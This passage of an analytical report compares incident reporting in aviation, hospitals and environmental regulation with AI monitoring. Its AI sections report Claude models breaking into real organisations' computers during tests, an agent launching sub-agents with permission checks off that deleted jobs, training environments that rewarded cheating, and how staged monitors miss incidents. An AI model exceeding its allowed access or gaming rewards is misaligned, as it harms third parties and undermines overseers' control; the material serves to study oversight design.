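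Bond argued that immunity was weakening enforcement. In 1976 and 1977 the FAA completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots, but the waiver prevented another 116. At least one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file one whenever they might have come close to a violation. Bond added that the FAA already knew about most of the problems ASRS identified.

John Burton, the congressman whose subcommittee oversaw the agency, examined the lost cases. In about 28% of them, the FAA had failed or been unable to ask NASA about a report within the 45 days allowed. In another 40%, he found deficiencies in the FAA's own equipment or procedures. NASA checked about 3,300 of the FAA's enquiries from 1978 and found a matching report for only 175. Of these, 21 involved deliberate acts or other matters that the waiver didn't cover, so the FAA could have punished someone, but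 its inspectors apparently didn't know the rules.

According to another study that Eisenbraun cites, only about 3% of ASRS reports concerned matters that the FAA might have punished. This suggests that most people who reported didn't need immunity, and that Bond could have removed it with little harm. Eisenbraun draws the opposite conclusion, because people often can't tell whether they have broken a rule. The waiver may therefore have reassured many people who turned out not to need it, though neither side could measure how many.

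Bond also pointed out that six out of ten incidents involving human error had been reported by observers or third parties, who weren't confessing to anything. John Leyden, who led the controllers' union, replied that controllers would be reluctant to report frankly if doing so could get pilots or colleagues into trouble; the waiver was valuable to them because it covered other people.

Some of the opposition rested on a misunderstanding. The president of the Air Line Pilots Association said that nobody would report an incident if the FAA could then build a case against them, but under Bond's plan the FAA would never have seen the report. Pilots decide whether to report based on what they believe the rule is, so a badly explained change could have reduced reporting even if the actual protection had hardly changed.

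The two sides compromised, and new terms took effect on 1 July 1979. The waiver now protected only people who could prove they had filed a report, and it no longer covered those with an earlier violation. The FAA could finish its investigations and record violations. In return, it wrote the ban on using ASRS reports for enforcement into its regulations. Reynard thinks that keeping the broader waiver would eventually have ended both the waiver and the reporting programme.

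### Reports since 1979

ASRS now receives more than 20 times as many reports as it did in its first months. The table combines the early figures with newer ones from NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, the aviation news outlet AIN (2025), and NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

| Period | Reports per month | Source |
|---|---|---|
| April to July 1976 | about 490 | Billings and colleagues |
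| Late 1970s | about 460 | Eisenbraun |
| March 1996 | 2,568 | NASA |
| 2023 | 8,841 | NASA |
| 2025 | about 11,000 | AIN |
| February 2026 | 8,846 | NASA |

The programme clearly survived the narrowing of immunity, but these figures can't show whether reporting dipped in the first year or two, and the later growth is ambiguous. Soon after the change, Eisenbraun predicted that the total might hold up because one incident could now produce two reports. Before July 1979, one report could protect a whole crew, but afterwards the captain and the first officer each had to file their own. The narrower immunity may therefore have produced part of the growth without NASA learning of any more incidents.

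The mix of people reporting has also changed. Controllers sent 44.5% of the first 14,000 or so reports, sending roughly 200 a month. In March 1996 they sent 83, about 3% of the total. In February 2026 they sent 266, again about 3%, while airline and air taxi pilots sent 4,695. Leyden had warned of the fall seen by 1996, since a controller's report no longer protected the pilots and colleagues it described. But in 1981 the controllers went on strike and the government fired three-quarters of them, which may explain the fall just as well. Relations were still poor in July 2007, when the Flight Safety Foundation's magazine *AeroSafetyWorld* quoted a safety official of another controllers' union as saying that the FAA's air traffic organisation practised "a blame and punishment culture".

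Alerts have not increased in proportion to reports. In its first three months ASRS issued 130 alerts about possible hazards, one for every 11 reports. In February 2026 it issued 36, one for every 246. Many recent reports may describe hazards that NASA has already raised, or NASA may have become more selective about issuing alerts. Either way, the programme's findings have grown less than the twentyfold growth in reports suggests.

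ASRS is still running. In 2025 some pilots feared cuts when the government asked for comments on the programme, but officials had told the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association that the review was routine, Wiles reports in *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*. By its 50th anniversary in April 2026, ASRS had received more than 2.3 million reports. The FAA has since strengthened the confidentiality of safety data that companies and others share through a separate partnership with industry, according to AVweb's *FAA Shields Voluntary Safety Reports*. That protection also excludes possible crimes, reckless conduct and intentional falsification, and it does not change ASRS.

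### When the filing changes

The number of reports can also jump when penalties and pilots' behaviour stay the same. After the 1981 strike, the FAA often cited a falling number of near midair collisions as a sign that flying was as safe as before. A consumer group, the Aviation Consumer Action Project, used freedom of information law to obtain the original reports from three of the agency's nine regions. Moore (1987) writes in *Aviation Safety*, a briefing for Congress, that the group found many reports the FAA had never entered in its database.

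Until then, the FAA had logged a report only after an inspector had investigated it. Inspectors never investigated some reports, and others never reached headquarters. When the agency recounted, its total for 1983 rose from 286 to 475, and its total for 1984 from 299 to 589. Reports had been rising steadily, not declining as supposed. From January 1985 the FAA logged every report on arrival, and it received 758 from pilots that year.

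Reports rose by about 150% from the original 1984 figure to the 1985 one, but almost two-thirds of that increase came from counting reports that the FAA already had. If the FAA had happened to introduce immunity that January, nearly all of the increase would have been credited to pilots. The formula for reports therefore needs a fourth factor, the share of submitted reports that the recipient records.

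Near-miss counts are also a poor guide to danger. Pilots decided for themselves what counted as a near miss, and the FAA set no minimum distance. In 1985, when the near-miss count was rising, there were 24 midair collisions, the second-lowest total in 20 years.

A drop in reports is also hard to interpret. Reports to a separate voluntary scheme that the Air Charter Safety Foundation tracks fell in the first half of 2025. The foundation's suggested explanations were seasonal effects, safer flying, better training and compliance, or lower participation. AIN thought lower participation might be the more likely explanation, because reports to ASRS had stayed high.

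### What changed besides the penalty

Publicity may account for some of the changes in reporting. The 1968 immunity came with a new form and a public appeal for reports. In 1976, unions and trade associations recommended ASRS to their members. Many pilots probably learned of the scheme through the 1979 argument in Congress and the aviation press. An evaluation that June had found that few people other than professional pilots and controllers knew enough about ASRS.

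Trust also builds over time. By 1996 ASRS had handled more than 338,000 reports without breaching anyone's confidentiality, so pilots then had much better evidence than pilots in 1976 that the promise was real. NASA also sends everyone who reports a letter of thanks and a copy of its safety newsletter. Reynard thinks most people would stop reporting if they saw no results. The FAA's *NASA Reporting* credits much of the programme's success to an industry advisory committee that helped design it.

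A trusted recipient can't be the whole explanation either, because NASA also runs the railway scheme modelled on ASRS, and few companies joined it. Anyone proposing an aviation-style scheme for AI would have to decide which features to copy, and aviation's history doesn't show which ones matter most.

Based on his experience, Reynard thinks that a reporting system could succeed without waiving penalties for violations that the authorities discover by other means, but that it must never use people's own reports against them. Bond's original plan would have tested this view by removing the waiver and keeping the confidentiality, but the compromise kept part of the waiver and so did not test it.

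## What studies of hospitals and polluting firms show

Aviation's rules changed for every pilot on the same day, so nobody could compare pilots who had immunity with similar pilots who lacked it. Such comparisons are easier in hospitals and factories, because wards in the same building can have very different managers, and regulators inspect some plants far more often than others.

### Wards that recorded more errors

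In the early 1990s, a member of a Harvard team counting medication errors in hospitals examined whether better-led units made fewer of them. *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (Edmondson, 1996) reports that, across eight units, detected error rates were higher where staff gave their nurse manager and their unit better ratings. The best units appeared to make more than ten times as many errors as the worst, according to CIO Insight's *Organizational Behavior*.

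The better units might really have made more errors, perhaps because their patients were sicker or needed more drugs. To look for another explanation, Edmondson brought in a second researcher, who interviewed and observed staff in all eight units without knowing the error rates or the hypothesis. In the two units that reported the most mistakes, nurses described mistakes as natural and normal to document. Other units had punitive managers. According to Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill*, one nurse who had made an error said, "I was made to feel like a two-year-old who had been bad."

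Edmondson concluded that a detected error rate depends on both how many errors people make and how willing they are to report them, and that willingness may matter more where errors have serious consequences. For willingness alone to explain the differences among the eight units, the units that reported least must have recorded fewer than one in ten of their errors, even if the units that reported most recorded all of theirs.

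Eight units are too few to settle the question. The second researcher's observations make candour the more likely explanation, but they don't show how many errors the nurses actually made.

Units in the same hospital differed in whether nurses spoke up about errors, which is the most useful detail for anyone designing a reporting scheme. Edmondson told Harvard Magazine that the effect was specific to small work groups, typically of four to 20 people, and depended on particular doctors and nurse managers. Units in one hospital normally share its written policy on errors, so policy is unlikely to explain the difference. The open managers discussed their own mistakes with staff.

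### What staff say and what they file

Much of the other hospital evidence comes from questionnaires. In one typical survey, 886 nurses at eight Korean university hospitals said how often staff reported near misses and what they thought of their supervisors' attitudes to safety. Such answers are hard to interpret because the same person supplies both, and a nurse who likes her manager may answer every question favourably, including the one about reporting. People's predictions of their own behaviour are weaker evidence still. Nobody checked whether the 72% of physicians who said they would report more if the law kept their reports out of litigation were right.

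Counting reports is a more direct measure of what staff do. Evans and colleagues (2007) compared ten hospital units in Australia that received a package of measures with ten that didn't. According to the systematic review *Factors that influence the recognition, reporting and resolution of incidents*, the package consisted of intensive education, more ways to report, changes in how the hospitals managed reports, and more feedback. Reporting rose more in the units that received the package. However, the researchers did not assign units at random, and they introduced all the measures together. Nurses may have filed more reports because they felt safer, because the form was quicker, or because they received more feedback.

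Education alone seems less dependable. *The co-design, implementation and evaluation of a serious board game* describes a game about raising safety concerns that junior doctors played at two hospitals. Researchers asked the doctors before and after the game whether they had reported any incidents, and the answers changed significantly at only one hospital. At the other, almost three-quarters of the doctors said they had discussed concerns informally with others, but this left the hospital with no record to count or analyse. The doctors may have feared making a formal report, or found the form tedious.

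Even a real increase in reports is hard to judge without an estimate of how much harm occurs. A 2018 study of 11 Massachusetts hospitals found preventable harm in 7% of hospital stays, according to *The Safety Action Feedback and Engagement (SAFE) Loop*. At that rate, a hospital with 20,000 stays a year would expect about 1,400 with preventable harm. If, hypothetically, its staff reported 300 of them one year and 400 the next, reporting would have risen by a third, but roughly 1,000 would still go unreported.

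### The conviction of RaDonda Vaught

In December 2017 RaDonda Vaught, a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, gave a patient a paralysing drug instead of a sedative, and the patient died. Vaught had overridden a safeguard on the electronic medicine cabinet to get the drug. She admitted the mistake to the hospital straight away and lost her job. Federal inspectors later found that the hospital had not reported the error to the state health department.

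Prosecutors charged Vaught with reckless homicide. In March 2022 a jury convicted her of a lesser crime, criminally negligent homicide, and of gross neglect of an impaired adult. The judge sentenced her to three years' probation.

The case shows that a hospital's promise of a just culture doesn't bind prosecutors. Under a just culture, a manager would ask why Vaught had used the override and whether her colleagues did the same. Vaught said that nurses there overrode the cabinet every day, which would be a reason to provide coaching and improve the cabinet. But Tennessee criminal law punishes some negligence that falls short of recklessness.

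Nursing organisations warned that the conviction would discourage nurses from admitting errors. This is plausible, but a nurse who tells a pollster that she would now hesitate might still report her next mistake. A proper test would compare the number of reports per patient before and after March 2022, in Tennessee and elsewhere, along with an independent count of harm. Even then, the result would be hard to interpret, because hospitals were just emerging from a severe wave of Covid-19 and exhausted staff may file fewer reports regardless of the conviction.

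### A discount for polluters

Since 1995, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has reduced fines under its Audit Policy for firms that find, disclose and correct their own violations. The policy divides a fine into two parts. The "economic benefit" part recovers what the firm saved by breaking the rule, such as the price of a filter it never bought. The "gravity" part is an additional punishment.

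The EPA waives all of the gravity part if the firm found the violation through systematic auditing, disclosed it unprompted within 21 days, corrected it within 60 days, and took steps to prevent another. If the firm met the other conditions but found the violation some other way, the EPA waives 75% of the gravity part. The firm still pays the economic benefit part in both cases. The policy excludes repeated violations and any that caused, or might cause, serious harm. The policy is therefore the kind of discount economic theory favours, and is much less generous than aviation's early waivers.

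Many companies wanted more protection. By August 2001, 21 states had passed laws giving firms some immunity for violations they reported. The EPA called these laws too broad and threatened to take regulatory powers away from states that passed them.

The EPA also pointed out that, by October 1999, about 670 organisations had disclosed actual or potential violations at more than 2,700 facilities. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) examined what these firms had disclosed. It compared 137 Audit Policy cases from 1994 to 1999, containing about 3,400 violations, with more than 20,000 violations that the EPA had pursued through its ordinary enforcement.

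| | Disclosed under the Audit Policy | Ordinary enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Failures to report or keep records | 91.5% | 17.0% |
| Violations of the Clean Water Act | 6.6% | 26.3% |
| Average fine per violation, before any discount | $5,674 | $17,800 |

The figures for the Clean Water Act and for fines in the right-hand column cover cases that the EPA decided itself. In cases that went to court, the average fine was $527,236.

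The phone company GTE accounted for 511 of the 600 violations that the EPA highlighted in a 1998 newsletter. It had failed to tell the authorities about batteries containing sulphuric acid at 229 sites. A missing notice can be serious, since a fire crew may need to know what is inside a building. Pfaff and Sanchirico therefore used fines as a second measure of severity, and these also suggest that most disclosed violations were minor. Firms also disclosed far fewer violations in total than ordinary enforcement found.

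### Why firms confessed to small things

The design of the discount probably explains part of this. Pfaff and Sanchirico consider a firm facing a total fine F, of which a share x is the gravity part. If the firm reports itself, the EPA waives that share, and the firm pays F × (1 − x). If it keeps quiet, it has a chance p of being caught and expects to pay p × F. Reporting is cheaper when

x > 1 − p

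The decision depends on what share of the fine is punishment and how likely the EPA is to find the violation by itself, not on the total size of the fine.

For GTE, the economic benefit was only $52,264, while the gravity part was $2.38 million, or 98% of the total. Reporting was therefore worthwhile if GTE thought it had more than about a 2% chance of being caught. But suppose a factory saved so much by not treating its waste water that the economic benefit made up half of its fine. It would report only if it thought it had more than a 50% chance of being caught. The policy therefore leads firms to report missing paperwork but not illegal discharges. Pfaff and Sanchirico could find the split for only seven other cases, and in five of them the economic benefit was 2% of the fine or less.

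Private lawsuits also make it riskier for firms to disclose illegal discharges than missing paperwork. Many US environmental laws let members of the public sue polluters. A firm that discloses a missing form and then files it is generally safe from such a suit, but one that discloses an illegal discharge may give its neighbours evidence to use in court.

Some firms may also have reported trivial violations to keep inspectors away from worse ones. Paperwork failures may be easier to find than leaks. The exclusion for serious harm removes some of the gravest violations before a firm decides whether to report them. The data can't distinguish between these explanations.

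A firm that audits itself, repairs a leak and tells nobody does not appear in the EPA's records, even though it may have done what the EPA hoped for. Pfaff and Sanchirico suggest a lighter fine for violations that a firm's own documents help to expose. This would not require the firm to disclose what it found, but other firms would then learn less from its audit.

### Whether inspections make firms come forward

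If firms report because they expect to be caught, disclosures should be more common after inspections and other enforcement. Short and Toffel (2008), in *Coerced Confessions*, assembled a large dataset on the Audit Policy and found that facilities were more likely to disclose violations if they had recently experienced one of several enforcement measures. Facilities were also more likely to disclose if they had immunity from prosecution for what they reported.

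In *Corporate self-policing and the environment*, by contrast, Stretesky (2006) found no evidence that inspections and enforcement increased disclosure, and concluded that regulators could do relatively little to encourage it. He compared all 551 companies that used the policy between October 1998 and September 2000 with 551 randomly chosen companies that the authorities had caught violating environmental law in the same period. Large companies used the policy more than small ones did.

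The choice of comparison group may account for much of the disagreement. Regulators find many violations by inspecting, so companies that they have caught are likely to have had more inspections than most. If disclosers and caught companies each had four inspections over several years, and an average company had one (invented figures), inspections would appear to have no effect in Stretesky's comparison but a large one in a comparison with companies in general. His result shows only how violators that confess differ from violators that regulators catch. For a regulator wondering whether more inspections would produce more disclosures, *Coerced Confessions* seems the better guide. Neither study assigned inspections at random, and inspectors may visit the very plants that have most to disclose.

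Evidence from accounting points the other way. Pfarrer and colleagues studied more than 2,500 public companies over eight years, 170 of which voluntarily corrected misreported earnings. Companies were more likely to come forward in response to informal pressure from others in their industry, and less likely in response to formal sanctions by regulators. Correcting published earnings is a much more public admission than sending a form to the EPA. Shareholders may sue and executives may lose their jobs, and a regulator's discount on penalties does little to prevent either.

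The United States may soon provide another test. The EPA's Audit Policy still has the text adopted in 2000, according to JD Supra's *How EPA's Audit Policy Can Benefit Compliance Focused Businesses*, and firms still use it. In the 2025 fiscal year, the EPA processed 538 disclosures or agreements with new owners, covering 957 facilities, according to its *Enforcement and Compliance Assurance Annual Results for FY 2025*. The average from 1997 to 2003 was about 500 facilities a year. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because new owners often report violations that previous owners committed.

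Meanwhile, the threat behind the policy has weakened. *EPA's Enforcement Report Press Release* (Sellers, Nost and colleagues, 2026), written for a research group critical of the agency, uses the EPA's public data to compare 2025 with 2024. Inspections under the main law on toxic substances fell from 1,284 to 834, and those under the Clean Air Act fell from 1,897 to 1,662. Of the cases that the EPA opened and closed within a year, 71% ended without a fine in the first year of Donald Trump's second term, up from 18% the year before. A firm that doesn't disclose a violation is now less likely to be caught, and less likely to be fined if it is. If *Coerced Confessions* is right, disclosures should fall over the next few years, although factory sales could hide the change.

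### Whether firms that confessed improved

A disclosure is more valuable if it leads the firm to fix other problems too. Toffel and Short (2011), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, concluded that firms that disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves later improved their compliance and environmental performance.

In the 2008 working version of *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, Toffel and Short matched each facility that had disclosed violations with facilities that hadn't, but that were in the same industry and had the same number of inspections, violations and enforcement actions in each of the previous two years. The sample had 19,986 facilities, of which 688 had disclosed. The researchers followed both groups for up to five years.

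The researchers measured accidental releases of toxic chemicals, such as those from a ruptured tank, because a facility that really checks its own equipment should have fewer of them. After disclosing, facilities had 20% fewer such releases than expected based on the matched facilities. They had averaged 1.7 releases a year beforehand, so this was about one fewer per facility every three years.

Facilities report these releases themselves, so staff may have reported a smaller share of their leaks. But a firm that has just begun to audit itself would probably notice and report more leaks, so a real improvement is more likely. Selection bias is a bigger worry, because a new plant manager who cares about safety might both disclose old violations and repair the tanks. Matching on past inspections wouldn't rule this out.

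The benefit was concentrated among facilities with no violations or enforcement actions in the year they disclosed or the two years before, where releases fell by 23%. At facilities with worse records, releases fell by 7%, which could easily be due to chance. Toffel and Short conclude that self-policing helps firms with good records improve but doesn't do the same for firms with poor ones. However, the evidence that the two groups differ is modest, because a gap this large would arise by chance about 6% of the time.

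Regulators also responded to disclosures. Facilities that had disclosed received 17% fewer inspections afterwards, though again only those with clean records benefited. The EPA had never promised fewer inspections, and one inspector told the researchers that a disclosure would make him more suspicious, because a facility that makes mistakes in one area is probably making them in others.

Toxic releases fell, which suggests that firms were not usually confessing to small violations to avoid inspections that would reveal larger ones. But if firms come forward because they expect inspections, rewarding them with fewer inspections weakens their reason to do it again.

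### Who bears the penalty

Nurses seem to report more when they are less afraid of being punished, while polluting firms seem to report more when they expect an inspection. This may be because a nurse who reports an error can personally lose her job or licence, whereas a company pays a fine out of its profits and can weigh that cost against the risk of being caught.

The studies support this only in part, because they varied different things. Edmondson compared units where admitting an error had different consequences, which changes the left-hand side of the condition for reporting, R + L < g × (S + M). Nobody varied the chance that a hidden medication error would come out. The studies of inspections looked at differences in g, the chance of discovery, among firms that the EPA was already offering a discount. Edmondson found an effect from the consequences of admitting an error, and Short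 and Toffel found one from inspections, although Stretesky did not. The condition predicts both effects for both nurses and companies.

Where reassurance and the threat of punishment both varied, both seem to have mattered, for companies and individuals alike. In *Coerced Confessions*, facilities responded to immunity as well as to enforcement. The US aviation waiver is worth most to individual pilots who think somebody may have seen their mistake.

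Inside an organisation, it does matter who is penalised, because the person who knows about an event rarely decides whether to tell the authorities. In *Patient safety management systems and activities related to promoting voluntary in-hospital reporting* (2021), Fujita, Seto and colleagues distinguish voluntary reports that staff make within a Japanese hospital from mandatory reports that the hospital sends to a national body, and argue that both systems have to work well. In Vaught's case, the nurse told the hospital and the hospital didn't tell the state, yet the nurse was the one who went on trial.

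The same gap exists in a factory. The EPA's Audit Policy gives a firm 21 days from discovering a violation to disclose it, but managers can't disclose a leak until a technician tells them about it. An inspection gives the company a reason to want that information, but it doesn't protect the technician, and a manager who is anxious about the next inspection may treat bad news more harshly than before. The policy's statistics treat each facility or company as a single decision-maker, so they can't show how often this happens.

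A direct test would count both the reports employees make to their managers and the reports their organisation makes to the regulator. Researchers could vary employees' protection at some sites and the frequency of outside inspections at others. If it matters who bears the penalty, protecting employees should mainly increase reports to managers, and more frequent inspections should mainly increase reports to the regulator. If inspections also led employees to tell their managers less, the regulator would receive more reports from companies that knew less about their own failures.

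## What flagging finds and what blocking adds

Companies also have to decide whether to flag a risky action or block it, which affects how much harm occurs and how much there is to report. Hospitals have tested a block in a randomised trial. The evidence on AI systems is weaker and comes mostly from companies' own accounts of what their monitors found and missed.

### A block on two drugs

Patients who take the blood thinner warfarin with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, a common antibiotic, are much more likely to bleed. Hospital ordering software usually warns doctors about the combination, but it produces so many warnings that doctors start to ignore them.

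Between August 2006 and February 2007, Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania tested a stronger measure, publishing the results in 2010. They randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians at two hospitals to one of two systems. One was a "nearly hard stop", which Penn Medicine says blocked the order unless the clinician certified, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed both drugs. The other was the hospitals' usual practice, in which a pharmacist contacted the clinician about the order. The usual practice resembles a flag with a very quick review, because it brings in a second person without blocking the order.

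The clinicians wrote 8,826 prescriptions for one drug or the other, and 342 of these set off an alert. The researchers counted an alert as successful if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes.

| | Nearly hard stop | Pharmacist |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 194 | 148 |
| Drug not reordered within ten minutes | 111 (57.2%) | 20 (13.5%) |

The block was about four times as effective. The ten-minute limit may exaggerate the difference, since a pharmacist who persuaded a doctor an hour later would not have counted as a success.

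The university's ethics board ended the trial after six months because four patients in the blocking group had waited for a drug they needed, two for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. The delays lasted up to three days, according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*, though none of the four came to harm. The board had at first rejected the trial because it thought the block would so obviously work that it would be unethical to give other patients only the usual pharmacist check.

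If the pharmacists' success rate had applied to the 194 blocked orders, about 26 would have changed anyway, so the block changed roughly 85 more. One treatment was delayed for every 21 extra orders changed. Whether this was worthwhile depends on how many of those patients would otherwise have bled, but the main result measures changed orders rather than bleeds. Some patients, including some with HIV, need both drugs, so not every order that was changed had been a mistake.

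Forcing clinicians to respond to a warning may achieve little if the order can still go through. *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response* (Strom, Schinnar and colleagues, 2010) tested such an alert for warfarin combined with anti-inflammatory painkillers and found that it worked no better than an ordinary passive warning. Still, almost all of the 69 studies reviewed in *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* found that alerts improved prescribing, even though clinicians override between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts.

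### Review in stages

AI agents produce far more transcripts than people can read, so companies review them in stages. A filter that takes little compute, such as a search for web addresses, discards most transcripts. A language model then reads the rest and flags suspicious ones for people to examine.

Anthropic used the first two stages on an unusually large scale in 2026, after discovering that its Claude models had broken into real organisations' computers during security tests. The models were not supposed to have internet access, but a misconfiguration had allowed it. Anthropic looked for other cases by searching about 481 million transcripts from its tests, training runs and agents for signs of internet access. Claude then read the 9.2 million transcripts that the search picked out and found four incidents, all already known to the company. Anthropic reported that there were no others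 of similar or worse severity.

The first stage therefore escalated 1.9% of the transcripts, or about one in 52. There was one incident for every 2.3 million escalated transcripts, and one for every 120 million scanned. A person who spent five minutes on each transcript and worked 2,000 hours a year would need about 20,000 years to read all 481 million, and nearly 400 years to read only the escalated ones. The model between the first stage and the human reviewers is therefore essential.

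Each stage can also miss real incidents, and later stages can't recover them. Suppose the filter passes on 95% of real incidents, the model flags 90% of those, and people recognise 90% of the ones they are shown. The whole process then finds 77% of real incidents, although every stage looks good by itself.

In Anthropic's routine monitoring of its internal AI use, which is separate from the big scan, only about 50 cases a week reach the last stage, human review. This figure comes from *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary of the company's own document on the security blog rud.is.

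### Why most flags are false alarms

One of the four incidents involved four separate runs, so seven transcripts contained a break-in, or one in every 1.3 million that Claude read. When real cases are this rare, most of the transcripts that even a very accurate monitor flags are harmless.

The table shows what would happen if the model caught all seven but also flagged some harmless transcripts. The error rates are invented, and the last column assumes that people review 50 flags a week.

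| Harmless transcripts flagged by mistake | False alarms | Real cases among the flags | Time to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 92,000 | 1 in 13,000 | 35 years |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9,200 | 1 in 1,300 | 3.5 years |
| 1 in 10,000 | 920 | 1 in 130 | 4 months |
| 1 in 100,000 | 92 | 1 in 14 | 2 weeks |

Even an extremely good monitor, one that wrongly flagged only one harmless transcript in 100,000, would have 13 false alarms in every 14 flags. If a company disciplined an engineer or closed an account for every flag, nearly all of those it penalised would have done nothing wrong. This is a strong argument against penalising people because of a flag alone, whether or not removing the penalties makes anyone more candid.

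The company could make the monitor less sensitive, but it would then miss more real cases. It could also hire more reviewers, but people who see mostly false alarms may begin to expect them. Anthropic had trouble reviewing flags when it checked its training environments, some of which rewarded cheating. By spring 2026, automated checks were finding faults faster than staff could deal with them, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Human reviewers also dismissed some correct flags as false alarms, which left flawed environments in use longer than necessary. Anthropic is now tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag.

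### Where nobody was looking

Anthropic's first scan, in July 2026, was much narrower. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that it covered 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. It missed the fourth, from January, because the search for relevant runs had overlooked a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff came across those transcripts in August while gathering material for METR, an independent evaluator.

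No monitor had read the transcript of the January incident, so none had misjudged it. Until that summer, Anthropic had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of its test transcripts. If a company samples 5% of its runs, it has a 95% chance of never reading the transcript of a given incident, however good its monitor is.

The larger scan is only partly reassuring. It found all four known incidents, which was a useful check on its accuracy. But a scan that caught only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time, and Anthropic already knew what these four looked like. The first stage also looked for signs of internet access, so it was poorly suited to finding damage an agent did inside the company's own network.

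Such damage occurred at Anthropic after an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster that held very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of these deleted a large number of jobs. Monitoring covered neither the employee's AI use nor the agents, and the company learned of the problem only because the jobs had disappeared, according to rud.is. Anthropic believes the agent was trying to delete its own jobs and made a mistake, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. A flag would not have saved the jobs, but a transcript would have helped explain the deletion.

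### What people notice first

People often find problems before monitors do. In *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025) analysed incidents at Microsoft between June 2020 and February 2024. As noted earlier, they found that people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents in generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in Microsoft's other cloud services.

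One reason is that the services were new. Almost half were still in development or preview, and many of their monitors were adapted from tools built for other kinds of software. These tools can easily detect that more than 4% of requests failed in the past hour, but they are less suited to detecting bad answers from a model. Users often reported those themselves.

The monitors' alarms were also false more often than in other services (11.0% compared with 3.8%). That rate is still far better than the shares in the table above, mainly because failed requests, unlike break-ins by an AI model, are common and easy to define.

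The study is more informative about reliability than safety. Of the serious incidents that Chen and colleagues examined in detail, about half involved slow or degraded service and over a third involved failed deployments. Only 14.5% involved invalid output, which included faults in the filters meant to stop harmful content. The 38.3% is also a share of only the incidents that somebody found, so the figures leave out any that both the monitors and the people missed.

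Incidents that people reported took longer to fix than those that monitors caught. Monitors often attached diagnostic data and a link to a troubleshooting guide, while a customer may know only that something went wrong. Even a company with good monitors needs an easy way for staff and users to report problems, and someone to turn vague complaints into something an engineer can investigate.

### Choosing between a flag and a block

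Whether to block an action depends on how likely it is to be harmful and what each kind of mistake would cost. If q is the chance that the action is harmful, H is the harm that a later reviewer could not undo, and C is the cost of stopping a harmless action, then blocking is better when

q × H > (1 − q) × C

Suppose the hosting firm's monitor sees the agent about to delete a folder and estimates a 5% chance that it is a live one. Stopping a harmless deletion wastes $10 of an engineer's time. If the firm has a backup, a wrong deletion costs $50 to reverse, so letting it through costs $2.50 on average, while blocking costs $9.50. The firm should flag the command and let it run. Without a backup, the loss might be $20,000. Letting the deletion through would then cost $1,000 on average, and the firm should block it. (All these figures are invented.)

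A flag is therefore usually enough if the firm can reverse the harm and somebody will read the flag in time to do so. It is also the better choice when the monitor's judgement is doubtful and a mistaken block would do serious harm. The drug trial was a difficult case because a mistaken block and a missed one could each hurt a patient, and the clinician often knew something that the software didn't. The clinicians could override the block, but four patients still waited for treatment. An override has to be quick enough to use in an emergency, but making it easier also makes the block more like an ordinary warning.

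A company can also learn things from flagging that it can't learn from blocking. If the hosting firm flags a doubtful deletion but lets it run, it finds out whether the folder was live, whereas if it blocks the deletion, a reviewer has to work that out and may never be sure. A firm could flag a certain kind of command for a month and count how many flags were justified before deciding whether to block it.

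Some harmful conduct becomes visible only over many requests, none of which would justify a block on its own. According to rud.is, Anthropic has caught several attacks on its customers only by comparing requests over time. This requires keeping transcripts long enough to compare them, which some customers have paid to avoid.

Flagging is not enough when the harm is severe and happens before anyone can review it. In one of the 2026 incidents, a malicious software package that Claude had published was online for less than an hour, but 15 outside systems installed it, so even a review the next morning would have come too late. In Anthropic's tests on the incident transcripts, its after-the-fact review would probably have missed one serious case that its new live blocking would have stopped.

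Blocking can get in the way of legitimate work, though. Anthropic leaves its standard cybersecurity blocks off during security tests because they would stop the behaviour the tests are meant to measure. After the incidents, it built a narrower monitor that detects attempts to escape a test environment or unexpected internet access. The monitor stops the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. A mistaken stop does little harm here because staff can usually repeat the test run, but mistakenly delaying a patient's antibiotic could do much more.

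Combining a flag with a block works only if they can't both fail at once. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's blocks on dangerous biological content were off for contractors who rate its models' answers. The setting that disabled the blocks also stopped the system from recording flags, so reviewers never saw the exchanges it would have flagged. About 50,000 people had some 133 million exchanges in that period. Anthropic later searched the transcripts it had kept and found no evidence of worrying misuse. But The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that discovering this gap made the company think it more likely that it has others it doesn't know about. With a record that is independent of the blocking system, reviewers can check afterwards what a failed block let through.

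### Whether flags lead to outside reports

None of these studies shows that flagging without blocking leads companies to report more events to outsiders. Strom's trial measured what clinicians ordered, and Chen and colleagues studied incidents in Microsoft's internal records. Anthropic told the affected organisations and the public what its scans had found, but it began looking only after OpenAI had disclosed a similar incident. Nobody can tell what Anthropic would have reported under a different policy on blocking.

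Flags could increase or reduce outside reports. A company that detects more events has more to report, but, as Arlen argued, it may look for them less often if it fears the consequences of recording them.

Blocks are likely to reduce reports for a simpler reason. In the earlier example, the hosting firm's agents made 200 unsafe deletions a year, the firm detected 50, and staff reported 20. If the monitor had blocked those 50, no customer would have lost a file to them, and the firm might have seen nothing to report. Other firms could still learn from the blocked deletions as near misses, but Sidhu and colleagues point out that AI, unlike more mature high-risk industries, has no widely adopted system for collecting near misses. A regulator that counted only incidents would see the firm's reports fall from 20 to none, even though its agents attempted as many unsafe deletions as before.

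## Mandatory AI reports backed by fines

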